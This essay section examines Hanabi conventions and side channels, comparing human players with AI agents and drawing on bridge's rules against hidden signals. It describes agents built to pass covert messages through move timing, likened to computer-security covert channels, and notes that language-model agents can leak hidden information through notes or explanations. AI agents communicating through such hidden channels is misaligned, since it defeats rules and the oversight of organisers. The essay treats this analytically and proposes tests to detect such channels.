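People differ most from the agents when a hint touches one card and the player responds with another. In 193 human plays, a player received a colour hint about one card and immediately played a card that no hint had touched. Based on the hints' literal content, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. This matches the finesse, except that in a two-player game the same person holds both the touched card and the card to play. Such plays are only about 2% of the total and contribute about a twentieth of the human gap. Level 5 agents hardly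 ever make them.

Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to produce hints about one card that get another played, because agents at each level interpret a move as if an agent from the level below had made it. If lower-level agents never give such hints, higher-level agents have no basis for learning them.

They also conclude that, on the conventions both groups use, people are no closer to level 5 than to level 2. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because they left out 11 of the 21 categories in which they compared the two groups. They excluded those categories because the human gap there exceeded that of every level. Dropping the categories where people differ most from the agents makes the two groups look more alike.

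The gap also changes during a game. For level 5, it averages 6.8 percentage points in the first five turns, peaks at 36.7 around turns 20 to 24, and falls to about 5 near the end. The actual failure rate stays between 2% and 3% throughout, so the gap changes because the agents take more literal risk in the middle of the game. In the opening, a hint about 1s is often enough by itself, and late in the game players may already know most of what they need. The human gap follows a similar curve, but it is 18.3 points in the first five turns and stays above level 5's late in the game.

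### Do the human results hold for other players?

Fukushima and Puphal repeated the analysis on the two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues had released. After filtering, 1,752 games remained, none of which were in the first set. The gap was 27.6 percentage points, and it varied across situations in almost the same way as before, with a correlation of 0.97.

This shows that the result doesn't depend on one sample of games. But both sets come from Hanab Live, whose community teaches the H-Group's system, so other people may not play this way. The second set contains only games that scored at least 13 points, which leaves out many failed plays and slightly widens the gap.

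Familiarity between partners made little difference to the gap. It was still 22.1 percentage points for pairs who had only one game together in the first set and whose players each appeared in no more than two of its games. These players had probably learned compatible conventions before they met, although they could have played together in games outside the sample.

### Blocking a convention

To test how many points conventions are worth, Fukushima and Puphal prevented level 5 agents from using them. Whenever an agent was about to make a certain kind of play, the program removed that option and the agent made its next choice instead. Each test used the same 1,000 decks.

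When agents were blocked from playing a card directly after a colour hint about it, their average score fell from 24.10 points to 22.07. But they often made the same play a turn later. Plays of cards with an earlier hint rose from 34% of the total to 66%, and the gap for these plays grew from 6.4 to 17.5 percentage points. The agents still had the information, and they lost points mainly because they acted on it later.

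When the researchers blocked every play of a card that had received only colour hints, the gap shrank to 3.5 percentage points and the average fell by 5.77 points to about 18.3. Level 1 agents average 20.9 without having learned any conventions, which shows how severe the test is. The blocked agents couldn't retrain, and their partners kept giving hints that nobody could act on properly. Agents with time to adjust would lose less.

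Blocking any frequent play disrupts a game, whether or not the play depends on a convention, so Fukushima and Puphal also blocked plays at random about as often. They sorted level 5's plays into narrower categories and tested the eight that contributed most to the gap. The largest made up 12.6% of plays and had a gap of about 57 percentage points, but blocking it lowered the score by only 0.39 points. Random blocking at the same rate lowered it by 0.27, and the difference of 0.12 could be due to chance.

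Blocking all eight together lost the agents 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each one separately add up to only 0.77. When the agents lose one way of using a hint, they can usually turn to another, but blocking several at once removes those alternatives. The size of the gap in one situation is therefore a poor guide to how many points a team would lose without that convention.

### Adding one rule to a search program

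*Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* describes the opposite test, in which James Goodman added a convention to a search program that had none. If a hint touches only one card in the next player's hand, the receiver assumes that the card is playable. If the receiver can already see that it can't be, they treat it as safe to discard. Senders avoid hints that would be false under this rule, so they can no longer tell the next player about a lone red card that isn't playable yet.

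The program chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations. In one version it finishes each simulated game with random moves, and in another it follows a set of simple playing rules. These are average scores from 200 games per entry, under lenient scoring and with one second per move:

| Version | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulations | 17.7 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 17.0 |
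| Random simulations, with the convention | 20.4 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 18.8 |
| Rule-based simulations | 18.3 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Rule-based simulations, with the convention | 19.6 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 19.3 |

The convention raised the average score in every case, by 0.6 to 2.7 points. Each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so the smallest gains are uncertain. The convention also raised scores at every time limit in a larger four-player test, with 500 games per setting.

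Adding the convention improved scores more than allowing much more time for calculation. In the larger test, the version with random simulations averaged 17.4 points with a tenth of a second per move. Giving it three seconds per move raised the average to 18.1, while adding the convention without extra time raised it to 19.4. The convention helped the version with rule-based simulations less, so the value of a convention depends on what else the player can do.

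### Agreement and inference in the same figures

Together, these results show that a partner's choices reveal a good deal about a hand beyond the literal content of the hints, and that teams that use this information score better. But the figures can't be combined into an overall share of information carried by conventions, because they measure different things. Cross-entropy measures uncertainty about all the hidden cards, the convention gap covers only the cards that players choose to play, and the blocking tests and Goodman's comparison measure points. Fukushima and colleagues state that their convention gap is not an amount of information.

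None of the measures separates meanings the team agreed on from meanings a sensible partner could work out. The decoder's 40% includes everything the agents could infer from each other's moves. In a simulation by Fukushima and colleagues, a partner that simply hinted at playable cards produced a gap of up to 15.5 percentage points. Many newcomers would guess Goodman's rule. The level 5 agents' 21.7 percentage points come from a method designed to avoid arbitrary codes.

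The 26.2-percentage-point gap in human pairs therefore doesn't measure how much the H-Group's written rules add. The finesse is the clearest sign that some of the gap comes from agreement, because reasoning alone doesn't tell a player which card to play. To separate agreement from reasoning more generally, researchers would have to change players' partners deliberately and see which plays stop working. The human–program games come closest to this, but none of the three programs used a code that its partners could have learned beforehand.

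The cross-entropy and convention-gap measurements also cover only two-player games. In a five-player team that uses an arithmetic code, one hint informs four people, and three of them may learn nothing useful from its literal content. The share of information that depends on agreement is probably much higher in such teams, but nobody has measured it on the same scale.

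## Where a convention ends and a side channel begins

Players can also pass information through a side channel, which is any means other than the choice of a legal move. For example, if Alice always pauses before a hint that means "keep this card", Bob can use the pause to tell what an ambiguous hint means. Tone of voice, gestures and glances can also be side channels.

The convention gap can't distinguish side channels from conventions, since both make plays succeed more often than the hints' literal content predicts. Partners who play live online can notice a long pause, so timing may account for some of the gap in the human games.

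### What the rules and the players allow

An English version of Bauza's rules forbids players from giving "hints or suggestions on other player's turns". Board Game Arena is stricter. Beyond the three moves, "No other communication is allowed."

A ban on all communication except hints would, if read literally, forbid much of normal play. In *Wait a Second*, Eger and Gruss (2019) give the example of the sarcastic discard, an H-Group convention in which a player discards a useful card to show that a teammate holds the other copy. The teammate learns exactly what one of their cards is without receiving a hint. Eger and Gruss consider such deductions an integral part of the game and point out that the rulebook lets each group set its own rules.

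The rules allow players to rearrange their hands and turn individual cards to help them remember hints. Teammates can see this, so a player who turns the wrong card sideways reveals a misunderstanding that someone can still correct.

Groups at a table often interpret the rules loosely. MediaCommons' *Watch what you (don't) say* describes a filmed game whose players thought the rule about hints limited what a hint could contain but didn't ban all other talk. In *The Hidden Rules of Hanabi*, Sidji, Smith and Rogerson (2023) observed three groups of mixed skill and identified handling the physical cards and continually negotiating the rules as among the techniques that helped people play well. Scores from such games are therefore hard to compare with those of programs that exchange only moves.

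Researchers who want a cleaner comparison restrict communication further. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a study of people playing with AI partners, allowed no speech, text or body language, which removed many potential confounding variables.

*Will's Blog* reports that many people call conventions cheating too, while others accept rules that players discover during a game but not rules that they agree on beforehand. The blogger replies that players also learn which teammates are bold and which are cautious, and nobody minds if they act on that. It would also be odd to let one group use a rule that it had picked up by habit but forbid the same rule to a group that had discussed it.

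### Four tests

Four tests could help a group decide which signals to allow:

- **Legal move.** The signal is a choice among the hints, plays and discards that the rules permit.
- **Price.** The signal costs the team a token or a turn.
- **Keyboard.** The signal would still get through if the players typed their moves into a computer.
- **Openness.** The whole team could state the signal's meaning aloud before the game.

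The table applies them to some difficult cases.

| Case | Legal move | Price | Keyboard | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pause before a hint | No | No | If partners can see the timing | Yes |
| A glance at a card | No | No | No | Yes |
| The order of pointing at cards | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| A deliberate misplay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A hat-guessing code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
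| A hint that touches no card | Depends on the edition | Yes | If the software accepts it | Yes |
| A random seed shared before play | Sends no message | Sends no message | Yes | Yes |

A player who hints red about three cards has to point to all of them, and can do so in six orders. The choice of order could carry log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits on top of the hint. The hint is a legal move that uses a token, but the order uses no extra token and is lost when a player types "red" instead of pointing. A group can close this channel by always pointing from left to right.

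**Deliberate misplays.** Suppose a team agrees that misplaying a card everyone knows to be useless means "keep your oldest card". This signal passes every test, but a team can use it at most twice in a game without losing. Each use takes a turn and one of the team's three lives and doesn't return a hint token, which is a good reason to use it rarely.

An arithmetic hat-guessing code uses only legal hints and spends a hint token on each, so it passes every test too. But according to *Will's Blog*, even players who use conventions typically frown on it as "too strong", because it reduces the game to mathematics. This objection concerns the spirit of the game rather than its rules. The blogger enjoys the code as a different kind of puzzle, in which players look for a sequence of moves that can still reach a perfect score.

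Some editions of the rules allow empty hints, such as "you have no blue cards", and others forbid them. Bouzy's larger code relies on these hints, so it is legal only under the editions that allow them. Either way, an empty hint uses a token and every player can see it.

Agents can share a random seed before play without learning anything about the cards, as long as the seed is unrelated to the shuffle. The seed only determines which code they use on each turn, as a very long written list of conventions could. If the same seed also shuffled the deck, the agents could calculate every card in it, and sharing the seed would amount to looking at their own hands.

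### Where the tests disagree

Requiring a signal to use up an extra token or turn would rule out some conventions that players generally accept. An H-Group player who holds several playable 1s can send a signal by playing them in an unusual order. The player has to play one of them first anyway, so the signal may use no extra token or turn. Withholding a hint also uses no extra token or turn, but teammates learn from it whenever the player could have given one. Both signals pass the legal-move test, because the player has chosen one permitted move over another.

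The openness test excludes almost nothing. A team can announce in advance that a long pause means "play your oldest card", but announcing it doesn't make the pause a legal move. The test still helps detect misunderstandings about the rules. If some members of a group would be surprised to hear a signal explained, the group probably hasn't agreed to allow it.

The result of the keyboard test depends on what the computer transmits. If players exchange moves by email, a 20-second pause is lost among much longer delays, but in a live online game the partner sees it. Some online players have written pauses into their conventions, so that waiting before a hint changes which card the hint is about, and a longer wait before a discard protects more cards. They also advise one another not to mistake these pauses for a slow connection.

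"Timing" can also mean the turn on which a player gives a hint. This sense raises no such problem, because hinting on this turn instead of the next is a choice among legal moves, unlike taking 40 seconds over a hint instead of five. Board Game Arena's *Hanabi page 2* uses the word this way when it advises players who are puzzled by a hint to consider "timing (why now?)".

### A team that communicates by waiting

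Eger and Gruss built agents that communicate only through waiting times. They compare this to a covert channel in computer security, through which a program that has access to secret data but no network connection may still send the data out. For example, the program can read from the disk in a pattern that makes the computer's disk light flash, and someone outside can record the flashes. A covert channel requires only something that the sender can influence and the receiver can observe.

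A Hanabi competition in 2018 gave each agent 40 milliseconds per move. Eger and Gruss divided this time into ten slots of four milliseconds. Waiting for 0 to 4 slots tells the partner to play one of their five cards, and waiting for 5 to 9 slots tells them to discard one. On each turn, an agent goes through these steps:

1. It measures how long the partner waited, divides by four milliseconds and rounds to the nearest whole number.
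2. It looks up the play or discard for that number.
3. It looks at the partner's hand and picks the partner's next move: play the playable card of lowest rank, otherwise discard a card that the team no longer needs, otherwise discard the highest card that isn't a 5.
4. It waits for the time that stands for this move, then carries out its own.

If an agent measures a wait of 29 milliseconds, it divides by four and rounds the result, 7.25, to 7, which tells it to discard its third card. The rounding tolerates errors of up to two milliseconds either way, so an agent has to finish its calculations within two milliseconds to reliably send the message that requires no wait.

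Each message is one of ten, so it carries log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The agents can send a message with every move, including a play or a discard, and doing so never uses a hint token. A hint-based code can recommend a move only when someone gives a hint, and a two-player team has at most 29 hints. The timing code largely removes this shortage, along with most of the difficulty that conventions are meant to overcome.

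The simplest version has the same weakness as the hat-guessing recommendations, because both players may play a copy of the same card and lose a life on the second copy. Eger and Gruss therefore made a careful version, in which an agent avoids playing a card immediately after its partner has played one. It gives a random hint instead, if a token is available. The content of the hint doesn't matter, because the agents use it only to pass a turn. This change improved the agents' scores significantly.

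Eger and Gruss anticipate the objection that using timing to pass information is cheating. They reply that the rules don't mention timing, and that people use it too, consciously or not. If a teammate gives a hint about a card as soon as a player draws it, the player will interpret the hint differently than if the teammate had hesitated.

Neither reply settles the matter. A rule that permits only hints, plays and discards excludes timing without having to mention it. People do reveal information through timing at an ordinary table, but a player who hesitates over a difficult choice hasn't agreed on ten waiting times with a partner. Timing would be a side channel in Hanabi, but it is a normal part of some other games. In The Mind, which Eger and Gruss also mention, players have to lay down their cards in rising order without discussing them, so the main skill is deciding how long to wait.

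### What a glance could reveal

Gottwald, Eger and Martens propose in *I see what you see* (2018) that an agent could use a person's eye movements to interpret ambiguous hints. If a hint could mean either "play this card" or "discard it", a look at the stacks would suggest the first meaning and a look at the discard pile the second.

They describe other situations in which a player's gaze might help:

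- **Competing hints.** Before giving a hint, a person looks back and forth between two of the agent's cards. If one could be a 5, the person may have been deciding whether to save it or to get another card played. The agent might then learn something about the card that the person didn't choose.
- **Counting copies.** A person knows that one of their cards is a 4, but not its colour. Before playing it, they look at all the discarded 4s and at one card in the agent's hand. The agent can infer that its own card may also be a 4.
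- **A new card.** The agent draws a card, and the person looks at it only briefly. It probably has no immediate use, whereas a useful card might lead the person to study the whole hand in search of a clear hint.

In the second situation, the person may not intend to communicate. They look at the 4s because they need to count them, and the agent learns something about its own hand from this. Because inferences from gaze are uncertain, Gottwald and colleagues propose using gaze only to give more weight to one of several interpretations that an agent already considers possible.

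Gottwald and colleagues built a two-player version of Hanabi that records where a person looks on the screen. Early recordings showed that players looked at some cards more than others, and that moving or newly displayed items attracted their attention. The agent still made random moves, so the experiment did not test whether information about a player's gaze improves its play. The researchers planned to compare games in which agents used the recordings with games in which they ignored them. Participants would know about the eye tracker in both cases, which might change their behaviour.

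Evidence from simpler games suggests that they would. In *Strategic Gaze*, Hausfeld, Hesler and Goldlücke (2018) recorded people's eye movements in four small games. Some participants' gaze was visible to another player in real time. Other participants' gaze was only recorded, and people who saw these recordings could interpret them and earned substantially more than people who saw no gaze. Eye movements became more informative when they were visible in real time and both players benefited from coordinating. Hanabi partners also want to be understood, so if an eye tracker shared their gaze, they could begin to signal deliberately with eye movements that had been unintended clues.

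### How bridge separates agreements from manner

Contract bridge has had to draw this line much more precisely. Four players form two competing partnerships and begin with an auction, in which they bid to win a certain number of tricks. Partners can't see each other's hands, so they give many bids agreed meanings. In one common convention, a player whose partner opens with one no-trump replies "two clubs" to ask whether the partner holds four hearts or four spades. The reply need not show any interest in clubs.

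The laws of bridge include the legal-move test. The current *Law 73* (2024) allows partners to communicate during the auction and play "only by means of calls and plays" (calls are bids, passes and doubles), with specific exceptions. The World Bridge Federation, which governs the international game, announced revisions to its communication rules in *Changes to the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2023). The revisions took effect on 1 January 2024, and the amended 2017 code was still in force in 2026.

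The law also requires players to make their calls and plays without emphasis, mannerism or intentional hesitation. Because people can't avoid every hesitation, an unintended change of speed is not an offence. But a player who notices one from their partner "must carefully avoid taking advantage of it". Only the opponents may draw conclusions from it, at their own risk. *Playing Bridge in Tempo at the Table* (2025), a guide for club players, explains that a quick call can suggest confidence to a partner, and a slow one can suggest doubt.

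A Hanabi group could adopt the bridge rule. In an earlier example, Alice's blue hint means that Bob's card is either the blue 2, which he should play, or the last blue 4, which he should keep. Suppose Alice takes a full minute to give the hint. Bob may suspect that she was worried about losing the blue 4. Under the rule, Alice has done nothing wrong, but Bob must ignore the delay and follow the convention, which tells him to wait. This is hard, because he can't easily know what he would have thought if Alice had given the hint at once. Bridge authorities can therefore require a fixed pause at certain points, so that a slow decision looks the same as a quick one.

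Prearranged side channels are more serious. The previous wording of the law, reproduced in the Polish bridge federation's *Communication, Tempo and Deception*, called them "the gravest possible offence". In a commentary on the 2017 code published by NZ Bridge, the World Bridge Federation's Laws Committee refers to the 2015 discovery that some world-class players appeared to have regularly and deliberately exchanged illicit information. The committee notes that players should carry out the manual tasks of the game uniformly, which leaves less room for hidden signals.

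The 2024 revision also added Law 89, as the English Bridge Union reported in a notice that January. The law allows authorities to use statistics as evidence of cheating. A significant correlation between a player's manner and their cards may count against the player, even if their partner never acted on it.

Researchers could look for side channels in Hanabi by checking whether players' pauses help predict their partners' cards after accounting for the moves. A correlation wouldn't prove that a team had agreed on a signal, though, because innocent players also take longer when the cards make a choice difficult.

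### Why bridge partners must explain their code

Bridge players must also disclose their agreements to their opponents. PZBS's *Partnership Understandings*, the text of Law 40, applies this duty both to agreements partners have discussed and to those they have developed through experience. Authorities can require each partnership to list its methods on a card, and can ban unusual agreements. A player who regularly departs from the announced meaning of a bid creates a new understanding with their partner, which they must disclose too.

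Bridge players don't have to explain inferences they draw from general knowledge of the game. Their opponents can make those inferences themselves, though they can't guess a private rule. Hanabi has a similar distinction between meanings the team has agreed on and meanings a sensible partner can work out.

Disclosure matters in bridge because opponents hear every bid. If they don't know that "two clubs" is a question about hearts and spades, they may assume that the bidder holds clubs and defend badly. The partnership would then gain from their ignorance as well as from the information it exchanged. Disclosure removes the gain from ignorance, and the partnership can still use the convention.

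A Hanabi team has no opponents to mislead, and a convention works only if the teammates know it. H-Group members publish their conventions so that they and other players can learn them, not because anyone would otherwise be at a disadvantage. Hanabi players have no duty to explain their conventions to anyone, but two bridge partners who used a random seed to change the meaning of their bids from hand to hand would have to give their opponents the seed, or their disclosure would be useless.

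Hanabi teams compete with each other only when people compare their scores. A team that sends messages through waiting times then has an advantage over one that uses only hints. Organisers need to know how each team communicates, and whether the rules allow it, before ranking the results.

### What software removes and what it leaves open

Software that passes on only the players' moves removes tone, glances, gestures and the order in which a player points to cards. Bard and colleagues consider Hanabi useful for research partly because it prevents cheap talk, the free messages that agents could exchange in earlier experiments.

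The software that runs the game can open new channels. Eger and Gruss showed that an agent can pass information through the time it takes to move. A time limit doesn't prevent this, and a longer limit allows more messages. The organisers of the 2018 competition later raised their limit from 40 milliseconds to one second. Divided into four-millisecond slots, one second gives an agent 250 possible messages, or almost eight bits per move. It needs only 125 to name any of the 25 kinds of card in any of five positions. The software can close this channel by holding every move back until a fixed time has passed.

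Shared memory can also be a side channel. Developers often run several copies of an agent inside one program. If one copy stores what it sees where another can read it, the second can find out its own cards without receiving a hint. This can happen through a programming error. The copies can safely share their network's weights, which are fixed before the deal and contain nothing about the current cards, but not notes they make during the game.

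The software can also reveal too much by itself. Under the ban on empty hints, the hints Alice may give Bob depend on his cards, so a program that shows Bob the list of allowed hints reveals which colours and ranks he holds.

Language models can also leak information through the text they write. The models that Ramesh and colleagues tested sometimes had to keep notes on what each player knew. Such notes do no harm if each player's notes stay private, but if a partner receives a note such as "Bob's newest card is the red 1", the hint becomes unnecessary. The same applies to an explanation that a model writes alongside its move. Developers therefore have to pass on only the move.

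Some researchers open an extra channel deliberately, but only during training, as with the greedy moves that the Simplified Action Decoder shows to teammates.

Testers can check for accidental channels by running each agent on a separate computer, relaying only its legal moves at fixed intervals, and using the same decks as before. If the team's average score clearly drops, the agents were probably relying on something other than their moves. A team that uses an ordinary convention, or even a hat-guessing code, should score as well as before, as long as its agents still have enough time to choose their moves.
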